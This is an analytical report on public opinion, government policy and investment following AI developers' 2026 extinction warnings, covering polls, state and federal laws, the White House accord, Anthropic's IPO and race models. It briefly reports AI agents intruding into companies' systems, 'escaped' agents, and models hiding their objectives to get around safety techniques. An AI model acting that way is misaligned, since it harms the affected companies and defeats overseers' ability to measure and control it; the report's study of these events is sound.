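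Kestin and Soares report a larger shift among a more receptive audience. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a talk at Harvard about his book, which argues that superintelligence would kill everyone, and Greg Kestin then raised objections. Among 89 people surveyed before and after, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster, if companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from about 50% to about 70%. Of the 15 who had known only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and none lowered it. The audience had chosen to attend, and Soares was both the speaker and one of the study's two authors. An hour of argument can evidently change the estimates of people who are willing to listen, but most voters never spend an hour on the subject.

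### Which warnings make people want to act

Trippenbach and colleagues tested whether the subject of a warning affects people's willingness to act on it. On 20 and 21 October 2025, they asked 1,063 Americans which messages would do most to get them to act, for instance by contacting an elected representative or signing a petition. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set, so each message appeared about 3,500 times.

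Of the six message themes, jobs scored highest, followed by children. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored noticeably higher than those about existential risk, although both were about mass death. Perhaps people respond more to a catastrophe when they can picture the weapon.

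Because respondents had to choose between messages, the method resembles political competition between issues more closely than an ordinary opinion question does. But it only ranks the messages, so a warning about extinction could have had a small effect on everyone and still come last. Three messages are also a small sample of what could be said about a theme. A single unpopular message about a chatbot therapist lowered the average for mental health, and better-written messages might have raised the score for extinction.

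Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and find it hard to relate to a danger outside their own experience, though they acknowledge inferring this from research on other subjects. Jobs were the winning theme, but while people in their focus groups cared a great deal about their jobs, they rarely connected the threat with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

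In Trippenbach's test, existential risk ranked last among the subjects at prompting people to act. The earlier experiments on distraction had found that headlines about extinction made people think AI more capable of causing it. The last-place result is therefore the most direct evidence that warnings of extinction can persuade people without moving them to act. However, the test took place in 2025, before AI agents had attacked real companies, and it did not examine whether a warning has more effect when it comes from a chief executive.

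### Searches and page views

Google searches are a partial measure of public interest. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low throughout 2023, despite the extinction statement, the open letter calling for a pause and an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a teenager who had been talking to a chatbot.

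Google reports searches relative to a peak, so "near zero" means few searches compared with the busiest period. Frightened people might also have searched for "will AI kill us" rather than for regulation. Even so, one boy's death apparently led more people to look for information about regulation than a warning of human extinction had. This fits Wiener's account of rare catastrophes, in which people respond to cases they can recall.

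Public attention was much greater in September 2026. Jacob Coxon's post about his resignation from Anthropic had drawn more than 110 million views on X by the time Axios published *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. That figure overstates the number of readers, because one person can account for several views and many people scroll past. But Axios describes an online panic, and says the post became far more explosive once Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, publicly backed it.

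Axios points out that better-known people, including Amodei, had been giving similar odds for years. The difference in September was that a little-known employee had quit his job over the danger and a colleague had agreed with him in plain language. At least at first, the staff's warnings seem to have contributed more to this burst of attention than the chief executives' own.

### Other reasons for worry in 2026

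In the summer before the September warnings, AI agents broke into real companies' systems. These intrusions gave the public an example of the danger, which it usually lacks according to theories of neglect. The intrusions would probably have alarmed people even without the executives' warnings.

The effects of the intrusions are difficult to separate from those of the warnings, because developers disclosed much of what the public knows about the intrusions and then cited them as a reason to slow down. Quinnipiac introduces its results with the phrase "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which covers both. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) correctly reports that Politico's result came after warnings from industry figures, but a single poll can't show that the warnings changed anyone's mind.

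Americans also worried about AI for reasons unrelated to extinction. In a Gallup survey, 27% of workers feared technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Pew found that the share of Americans who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over 20 years rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in June 2026. CBS News found that people who expect AI to take jobs are also more pessimistic about it in other ways. Fear of losing their jobs may make people more willing to believe AI could cause a catastrophe, or the fear and the belief may both come from a general dislike of the technology.

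Data centres, the large computing facilities that AI companies need, have made AI a local issue. Gallup reported in May, months before the September warnings, that seven in ten Americans opposed having one built in their area, and 48% were strongly opposed (Jones, 2026, *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area*). In Pew's autumn survey, 61% of voters disliked political leaders who support building data centres nearby, and 8% liked them.

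The Talking Points Memo opinion piece *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats this opposition and the fear of extinction as distinct sources of hostility to AI. If that is right, the 44% of voters who told Pew that AI was very important included some who cared only about their electricity bills, so fewer voters must consider an AI catastrophe very important. American power bills probably don't explain all of the worry, though, because YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* describes growing concern in Britain in the week of the warnings.

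In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little different from March. This suggests that neither the intrusions nor the warnings changed people's general opinion of AI much. The events of the summer and autumn may have given people who already disliked AI another reason to dislike it.

### How researchers could separate the causes

Politico's survey began the day after Amodei's essay of 12 September, and the CBS News survey began three days later, so neither provides a baseline from before the essay. If a pollster had asked the same question every day from June, researchers could have looked for a jump after the first intrusions became public and another after Coxon resigned. They would still have struggled to separate the effect of the resignation from that of Amodei's essay, which followed soon afterwards.

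A randomised experiment could separate the effect of a developer's warning from the effect of a reported intrusion. Researchers would randomly assign people to read a neutral article, a warning that doesn't mention an intrusion, a report of an intrusion that doesn't mention a warning, or both the warning and the report. Several weeks later, they would ask everyone an open question about the country's most important problem. The delay would show whether any effect lasts, and the open question would measure salience rather than agreement.

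Suppose that 3% of those who read the neutral article named AI, compared with 4% of those who read the warning, 6% of those who read about the intrusion and 12% of those who read both. The warning would add one point alone but six points among people who also read about the intrusion. Warnings would then matter mainly because they help people interpret events. If the last figure were 7%, the warning would add one point either way, and the intrusion would account for most of the combined increase.

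The same experiment could include articles about layoffs or a local data centre. Researchers could also compare towns that face a data centre proposal with similar towns that don't. If fear of extinction had risen equally in both sets of towns, disputes over data centres would be an unlikely cause. The experiment with articles would be harder to run now than in 2023, because most Americans, and therefore most of the neutral group, have already come across some of the warnings.

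### Agreement without priority

Other polls from the autumn of 2026 also put AI well below voters' main concerns. In an AP-NORC survey reported in National Herald's *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for the next Congress, compared with about eight in ten for lowering living costs and seven in ten for ending the war with Iran. AI's highest ranking came in a September Emerson poll, which placed AI regulation immediately after immigration and gasoline prices, according to UA.News. That poll coincided with the burst of publicity, so it may have measured concern at its peak.

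Part of the explanation is that other problems competed for public attention in 2026. The share of Americans who were very concerned about gasoline and energy prices rose from 43% in January to 74% by early October, after the war with Iran had begun. Posner argues that overloaded officials ignore risks below some threshold, and voters preoccupied with war and rising prices probably do much the same.

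Voters also had no obvious way to act on their concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) to a report on its July survey shows that 51% of Americans agreed with neither party on AI policy. The figure was 25% on the economy and no higher than 33% on any of the other 11 subjects. This may be changing, since 54% of Democratic voters and 34% of Republican voters called AI very important to their vote that autumn. A dispute between the parties could bring AI more attention, but it could also lead Republicans to dismiss the danger because Democrats worry about it.

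The prediction that a new catastrophic risk gets little attention has been half right. Many people know about the danger from AI and accept that it could be extreme. The developers are partly responsible for this, as are ChatGPT, independent scientists and the intrusions. But most voters have not put the danger ahead of ordinary problems.

The public's wishes are still fairly clear. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards, even if that slowed development. Politico found that 48% favoured a pause and 31% opposed one. When Quinnipiac offered slowing down as a separate choice, 47% chose it, while 30% wanted developers to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems. Politicians risk little by disappointing these people as long as most of these voters base their vote on other issues.

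## What governments have done in response to the warnings

Political uptake is the series of steps by which a concern becomes government action: a mention in a speech, a hearing, a voluntary commitment, a binding law and finally enforcement. Senators can quote a warning, committees can hold hearings on it and presidents can ask companies to sign pledges without any company having to obey a new rule or changing what it does.

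Only an enforced law can compel an unwilling developer. The earlier steps can still matter, since most laws begin with speeches and hearings, but governments can stop at any step or return to an earlier one. The table shows the furthest step each main response had reached by early December 2026. A bill that has not passed binds nobody, so it ranks with hearings.

| Response | Furthest step | What officials cited |
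|---|---|---|
| US Senate hearing, May 2023 | Hearing | Altman's own earlier warning |
| Bletchley summit, November 2023 | Voluntary commitment | The 2023 extinction statement |
| EU AI Act | Binding law, with fines possible since August 2026 | Mainly other harms |
| California's SB 53 | Binding law, in force since January 2026 | An expert panel's report |
| New York's RAISE Act | Binding law, in force from January 2027 | California's law and federal inaction |
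| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Bill | Scientists, AI staff and hacking incidents |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Voluntary commitment | The merits of self-regulation |
| New York City Council, October 2026 | Hearing | Testimony from former AI staff |

### The first wave

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out Altman's 2015 remark about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, which was Blumenthal's own biggest long-term worry. Altman answered about jobs. He said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong" only after Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside him, pointed out that Altman hadn't said what his worst fear was.

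In July 2023 the White House persuaded seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to promise that they would test models for dangers before release and protect the weights from theft, but there was no penalty for breaking the promise. In October President Biden issued an executive order that required developers to report safety tests of their most powerful models. Trump rescinded it soon after returning to office, according to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026). Congress did even less. In 2024 a bipartisan group of senators recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it, but there was little follow-up.

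Britain took the warnings more literally. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in May 2023 and quoted the extinction statement in a speech that October. A week later he hosted a summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several developers agreed to let governments test new models before release. Sunak's speech directly links the developers' warnings to a government's decision, but independent scientists had also signed the extinction statement, and ChatGPT had already made AI a popular subject.

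Political interest in the warnings then faded. At another summit, held in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. By then Altman and Amodei had softened their own tone, so politicians were not ignoring increasingly urgent warnings.

### Binding laws in Europe and the American states

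Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, also quoted the extinction statement in 2023. But the Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and had focused mainly on uses such as hiring and policing. Legislators later added duties for general-purpose models. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce large-scale risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover.

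Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The law applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and it sets the strictest requirements for those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who disclose serious dangers.

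New York's RAISE Act is similar but gives large developers only 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office to oversee them. Illinois also has a law on frontier developers, SB 315.

Under the version of California's SB 813 that state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025, private bodies approved by the state would certify AI developers, and certified developers would have a defence in lawsuits over injuries or property damage. This could give companies a strong reason to accept outside checks. It could also be the trade that Sacks warned about, in which an approval process replaces liability, so the value of certification would depend on how strict the private bodies were.

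SB 53 is weak on enforcement. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, which is less than half an hour's revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without the safeguards its own plan called for. OpenAI denied it. Disputes like this are possible only because the law lets the state hold companies to safety plans that used to be voluntary.

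Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah who used to work at Google, proposed a similar law. His bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it also called for child-protection plans for popular chatbots. In February 2026 the White House wrote to the leader of the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, and he plans to reintroduce the bill.

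The letter to Utah was part of a wider federal effort against state rules. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some broadband money from states with "onerous" ones, and that in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of this was a statute, but it may still have had an effect. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a milder one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department.

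### Trump's answer to the developers

Two days after Amodei's September essay, Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and described efforts to limit the technology as a "SICK conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. PJ Media's *Trump Goes After AI Doomers* (2026) reports that he phoned Jensen Huang during a live interview that day and assured the audience that "the robots will not be taking over".

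Business Standard's *Sick conspiracy against AI, data centres* reports that Trump also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". He took their request as a sign of poor business sense rather than sincerity. His adviser David Sacks makes nearly the opposite claim, that the rules are regulatory capture. The same rule can't both bankrupt OpenAI and secure its position, so the two men could both be right only if they were talking about different rules.

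In practice Trump objects more to general rules than to government intervention. In the same series of posts he boasted that his administration had stopped Anthropic from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. Business Standard reports that the government had temporarily banned one of the company's more advanced models and that the Pentagon had tried to label the company a security risk. The ban suggests that Trump doesn't consider AI harmless. It is a stronger measure than anything in SB 53, but a company can't plan around decisions that depend on one president's judgment.

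Other Republicans disagreed with Trump to varying degrees. Vance was open to careful regulation but worried about competition with China, according to Hill (2026) in *Trump Condemns Warnings From AI Experts As A ‘Sick Conspiracy’*. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri opened an investigation into OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, agreed to argue for human control of AI at the same event as Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. PJ Media's conservative columnist called Trump's hoax label unhelpful and said people should listen to the warnings and act with appropriate caution.

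Democrats mostly wanted binding rules. Senator Jon Ossoff complained of "the crushing weakness of our politics" compared with the size of the problem, and ABC News reports that Barack Obama urged possible presidential candidates to prepare a clear plan. Rick Scott, a Republican senator from Florida, doubted that Congress could pass anything on AI when it had not even passed a budget.

### One warning, opposite policies

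If AI could soon become powerful enough to endanger humanity, governments have reason to restrain whoever is building it. But that power may also make them want their own companies to build it before a rival's do. Amodei's essays make both arguments, so officials can quote whichever they prefer.

Suppose an official thinks that going as fast as possible carries a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 20% chance of losing the lead to China. He thinks slowing down would cut the first risk to 6% but raise the second to 30%. If he counts the catastrophe as 100 points of harm and losing the lead as 50, the expected harm is 20 points for going fast and 21 for slowing down, so he would go fast. If he counts losing the lead as only 10 points, the totals are 12 and 9, and he would slow down, even though he accepts the same warning in both cases.

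The disagreement is therefore partly about China and partly about whether anyone could control a superintelligent system. Officials who expect the winner to control it have a reason to race. But if nobody could control it, building it first would be no advantage, and the Chinese government would have as much to fear as the American one. Sanders' bill is based on the second view. Its sponsors want international agreements, supported by export controls, to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

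China's position is more complicated than Trump suggests. He said Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI, according to NDTV's *"SICK Conspiracy": Trump Rejects "Hoax" Warnings AI Could End Humanity*. Yet the day before, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, had warned in an article that AI endangered national security, and he singled out models from Anthropic and OpenAI that were capable of hacking. Chen feared that foreign powers would use AI against China, which could be a reason to negotiate or to catch up. Later that month, Trump and Xi discussed AI and agreed that safety measures were needed, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*

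People who consider the warnings a hoax or a bid for advantage don't have to weigh these risks. A stronger warning from the same companies gives them no reason to change course, and they may see it as further proof of a campaign. Sacks has blamed AI alarm on a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex".

### The White House accord

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, suggested that Trump and the AI executives should "go in a big room, close the door and sort this out", according to Salon's *"Hoax": Trump dismisses AI concerns among bipartisan calls for regulation* (2026). They did something close to this on 29 September, when Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Huang signed an accord with Trump, who called it morally binding. Their companies promised internal controls to track what their models can do, teams to run those controls, outside auditors, and an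 independent committee to supervise the teams.

At a White House meeting in early December, the companies agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, according to iDNES.cz. They want the committee to hold its first meeting by 31 January 2027. It was therefore too early to tell whether they had kept the accord. The auditors will depend on the companies for their fees, and the accord is only a moral obligation, which no court can enforce.

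The accord at least applies to all the largest American developers, including Meta and xAI, which have been less willing than Anthropic to invite outside scrutiny. This partly addresses the developers' usual objection to acting alone. But a company that fell behind its competitors could stop cooperating without breaking any law.

Trump then created a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and put the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reports. Its purpose is to keep America ahead in superintelligence. The Justice Department set up an accompanying task force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) summarises the memorandum that created it, which concentrates on misuse by foreign states, criminals and fraudsters and calls for proposals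 that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation". Both bodies adopted the developers' word for the danger, superintelligence, but treat it mainly as an asset to protect.

### Sanders, the United Nations and New York

On 23 September Sanders and Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently ban building superintelligence and would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Developers would then need approval before deploying advanced systems. People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as forced dissolution.

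The bill's definition of superintelligence would be hard to apply. According to MeriTalk, the bill's summary covers a system that can match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that somebody could easily modify to do so. Some existing models arguably meet that test. The sponsors' press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes a system that surpasses people across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. A developer who risks prison could reasonably ask which description a court would use.

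Sanders and Casar relied more on scientists than on chief executives. They quoted the executives' concerns mainly to argue that the companies were "racing ahead" regardless, and Sanders' office gave the summer's hacking incidents as its immediate reason for acting. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names two AI company employees who supported the bill, Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe of OpenAI and Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind. Scholz, speaking for himself, said that an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. The bill had almost no chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

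*Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026) reports that technology executives urged the United Nations to act the same day. Altman and Amodei were briefing the Security Council, which can bind every UN member, though the United States and China can each veto its decisions. In November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI, and Hassabis endorsed it. So far no government has signed such an agreement.

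The New York City Council held its hearing on 5 October. Jacob Coxon, the former Anthropic researcher, said it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI on the current path. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta sent staff, but Musk's SpaceX did not. According to The Indian Express, council members were considering proposals to make companies disclose information about their AI tools, require outside approval for systems in the city, and give whistleblowers a share of any fines. A city can control what its agencies buy and perhaps what businesses sell there, but it has little power to stop a company from training a model in another state.

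### The midterms and the bills before Congress

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and gained six governorships. Starting in January, they will have at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lau and colleagues say voters appear to have given lawmakers a mandate on AI, citing an NBC exit poll in which more than half said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice.

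That question combined two subjects, and data centres probably accounted for much of the answer. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) credits opposition to data centres with shaping key races. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, but not the most important issue. It also found that most Republicans, too, opposed having one nearby but still voted mainly for their own party. A separate exit-poll report from CBS News (2026) attributes the Democratic victory mainly to the economy and disapproval of Trump. The election gave power to politicians who favour stricter AI rules, but few voters seem to have chosen them to prevent human extinction.

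Democrats will find it easy to hold hearings and issue subpoenas, but harder to pass laws. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans to join them. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July 2026. It uses the same computing threshold as SB 53 and would stop states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. A related House draft in June had proposed a three-year freeze on state AI laws (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026), and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against it. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said at a December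 panel (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

After the election Trahan began rewriting the bill so that it would override only weaker state laws. Her version would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. AI development of this kind was one of Amodei's two main reasons for slowing down in September, so the change may be the clearest sign of his essay's influence on a federal bill, though safety researchers had raised the same danger for years. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

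In early December lawmakers still had not agreed on what a federal law should contain. Proposals included continuous independent evaluation and a "kill switch" that would let certain companies shut down their systems, according to CityNews' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). More than two dozen House members from both parties had formed a caucus on AI safety. It plans to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

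Restrictions on selling chips to China were more likely to become law. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported adding them to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Democrats and Republicans who disagree about whether American developers are dangerous can still agree to deny China the chips. The first new federal AI law after the autumn's warnings could therefore restrict China while leaving American developers free to continue.

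### Whether the warnings made governments faster

On 30 November, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Axios wrote in an article republished by Ya Libnan that there were "no new laws, no real enforcement". But eleven weeks is a short time to pass a law. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each took about nine months from introduction to signature, and Congress spent much of that autumn campaigning. A fairer test of the September warnings' effect would be whether Congress has passed any AI legislation by the summer of 2027.

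Congress can move faster in an emergency. ABC News compares AI with the 2008 financial crisis, when George W. Bush signed a $700 billion rescue law less than three weeks after Lehman Brothers collapsed. But the losses were already happening then. "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment," Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told ABC News. The break-in at Hugging Face apparently wasn't enough to make Congress act, although it led some members to push for action. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties cited escaped AI agents in September when they asked their leaders to speed up pending bills.

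The executives' September warnings probably sped up the easier steps. Trump signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's essay, even though he had called the danger a hoax in between. The heads of six competing companies would have been very unlikely to attend that ceremony if none of them had been asking for oversight. But the incidents, the staff's warnings and an approaching election also added to the pressure to act.

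The most recent warnings came too late to influence the AI laws that the governors of California and New York signed in 2025, but earlier warnings are a more plausible influence. The group that published the 2023 extinction statement also backed SB 1047, which led to SB 53, the California law. SB 53's protection for whistleblowers followed complaints from former OpenAI staff. Without AI executives' signatures on the 2023 statement, Scott Wiener, the state senator who introduced both bills, would have had more trouble persuading colleagues that catastrophe was a proper subject for a state law.

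Other causes were at least as important. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom appointed a panel of academics, and Wiener drew on its report for his new bill, SB 53. The panel discussed how tobacco and oil companies had kept evidence of harm from the public, and recommended more transparency for AI. California thus required transparency partly because it feared that AI companies might one day hide such evidence too. Most state activity on AI had nothing to do with extinction. CCIA, a technology trade group, counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025, including SB 53.

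The laws were also cheap for the states. California pays for an office to receive incident reports and some lawyers to read them, while developers bear most of the cost, so it had little reason to wait for other governments to act first. Leading developers published safety plans before the state required them. But a real slowdown in AI development could cost California tax revenue and jobs, while most of the added safety would go to people elsewhere.

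SB 1047 and SB 53 are unusually easy to compare because the same senator wrote both, the same governor decided on them a year apart, and the warnings were public throughout. If anything, executives sounded less alarmed in 2025 than in 2023. Newsom vetoed SB 1047, the stricter bill, which most of the large developers had fought, and signed the milder SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed. Other things changed between the two decisions, including the release of the panel's report, but what companies were willing to accept seems to have influenced the outcome more than their leaders' warnings about the end of humanity.

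## Why investment has accelerated alongside the warnings

Neither the new laws nor the warnings have visibly slowed investment in AI. Anthropic is the most useful company to examine because Amodei has warned so insistently and because it had to disclose its finances before selling shares to the public in November 2026.

Anthropic's revenue grew twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI’s ‘existential risk’ to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that the company took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $2.5 billion in the same months of 2025. Investors valued it at $61 billion in mid-2025, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), and at about $1.5 trillion when it listed, some 25 times as much.

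Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on computing in 2025 and has promised to spend far more. In September 2026 its draft prospectus listed $518 billion in planned spending on data centres and chips. By late October its computing commitments had reached $750 billion, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (Anews, 2026) gives a figure of $895.4 billion by the time of the listing, with about $70 billion due within a year. The total grew by more than 70% in about two months after Amodei first wrote that developers must slow down.

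These reports may not all count the same contracts. Anthropic also needs much of the capacity to serve customers, so it could buy more computing and still train new models more slowly. But the contracts will make it harder to slow down later, because Anthropic will need its revenue to keep growing to pay for them. It must pay Google $111 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $31 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report that Mowshowitz quotes. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the company also expects to pay Elon Musk's SpaceX about $3.1 billion a month from December.

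### The prospectus and the share sale

Anthropic's prospectus, published on 26 October, devotes 93 of its 335 pages to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misused it or gave it a lot of autonomy. It also told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* that the company admitted this may make it less able to measure how well aligned the models are.

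This is weaker evidence of candour than it looks. US law requires a company that sells shares to describe the risks that could hurt investors, and lets investors sue if it leaves out something important, so lawyers tend to list everything. Jay Ritter, who studies share sales at the University of Florida, points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that very long lists are common. Anthropic had another reason to mention extinction. Its chief executive had publicly put the chance of disaster as high as 25%, so leaving out that risk would have exposed the company to a lawsuit, even if everyone else there thought he was wrong.

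Anthropic's description of the danger is a little more informative, because its lawyers had some choice about the wording. Mowshowitz complains that existential risk appears only briefly and in the passive voice, and that the company mostly treats alignment as an ordinary engineering problem. He thinks Anthropic wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. So Amodei's warnings now appear in a document for which his company is legally answerable, but in a milder form than in his essays.

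Despite the warnings, investors bought 980 million shares from Anthropic and its founders on 18 November. The shares sold for $83 each, above the $70 to $78 the company had expected, and raised $81.3 billion. Investors ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Officially Prices Its IPO At $83 A Share In $81.3B Debut*. Other companies bought another $26 billion of shares privately. Newspapers called the offering the largest stock market debut in history, although SpaceX raised about $86 billion in June, including the extra shares its banks bought. Anthropic's total could reach $93.5 billion if its banks also buy extra shares.

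Anthropic's shares rose 17% on their first day, even though the Nasdaq, where they are listed, had fallen more than 11% since early October. In NPR's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), analysts worried about a bubble and doubted whether all the spending would pay off. Nobody in the article cited the risk of an AI catastrophe as a reason not to buy the shares.

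### The race between developers

Sam Altman offered one explanation for this growth at a conference in the week of the listing. He described the rivalry between developers as a "race dynamic in the fog of war" and called it a bad thing, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). In such a race, each developer would prefer everyone to slow down, but gains by going ahead when it can't rely on the others to slow down too.

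Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman set out the best-known model of such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams are trying to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of capability and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest value of capability minus care finishes first. The winner's level of care is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster that ruins everyone. The model also includes enmity, which is how much a team minds losing to a rival. At 0 it doesn't mind at all, and at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

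Suppose one of two teams leads by 0.3 and both know it. If enmity is 1, the leader can set its care no higher than 0.3 without making it worthwhile for its rival to cut corners and overtake. The chance of disaster is therefore 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the rival has less to gain from overtaking, so the leader can raise its care to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%. With two teams, the leader's care equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1.

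Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that extra teams and extra enmity can both make disaster more likely. Better information about who is ahead can too, since a team that knows it is behind also knows how much risk it must take to win. That suggests Altman's fog might be a good thing, but the model doesn't let teams make agreements. Real developers could make them, and would need to see enough of one another's work to check that everyone was complying.

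The model also implies that a developer with a long lead will be more careful. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos offers some support for this. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told NPR that the company held it back when it believed it was ahead of its competitors.

A simpler game shows why a developer might race and still ask a government to stop it. Two firms compete for a prize worth 100, and one of them will win it unless there is a catastrophe. Each can race or hold back. The chance of catastrophe is 20% if both race, 15% if only one does, and 5% if neither does. A firm that races alone has a 90% chance of finishing first. Otherwise each has a 50% chance.

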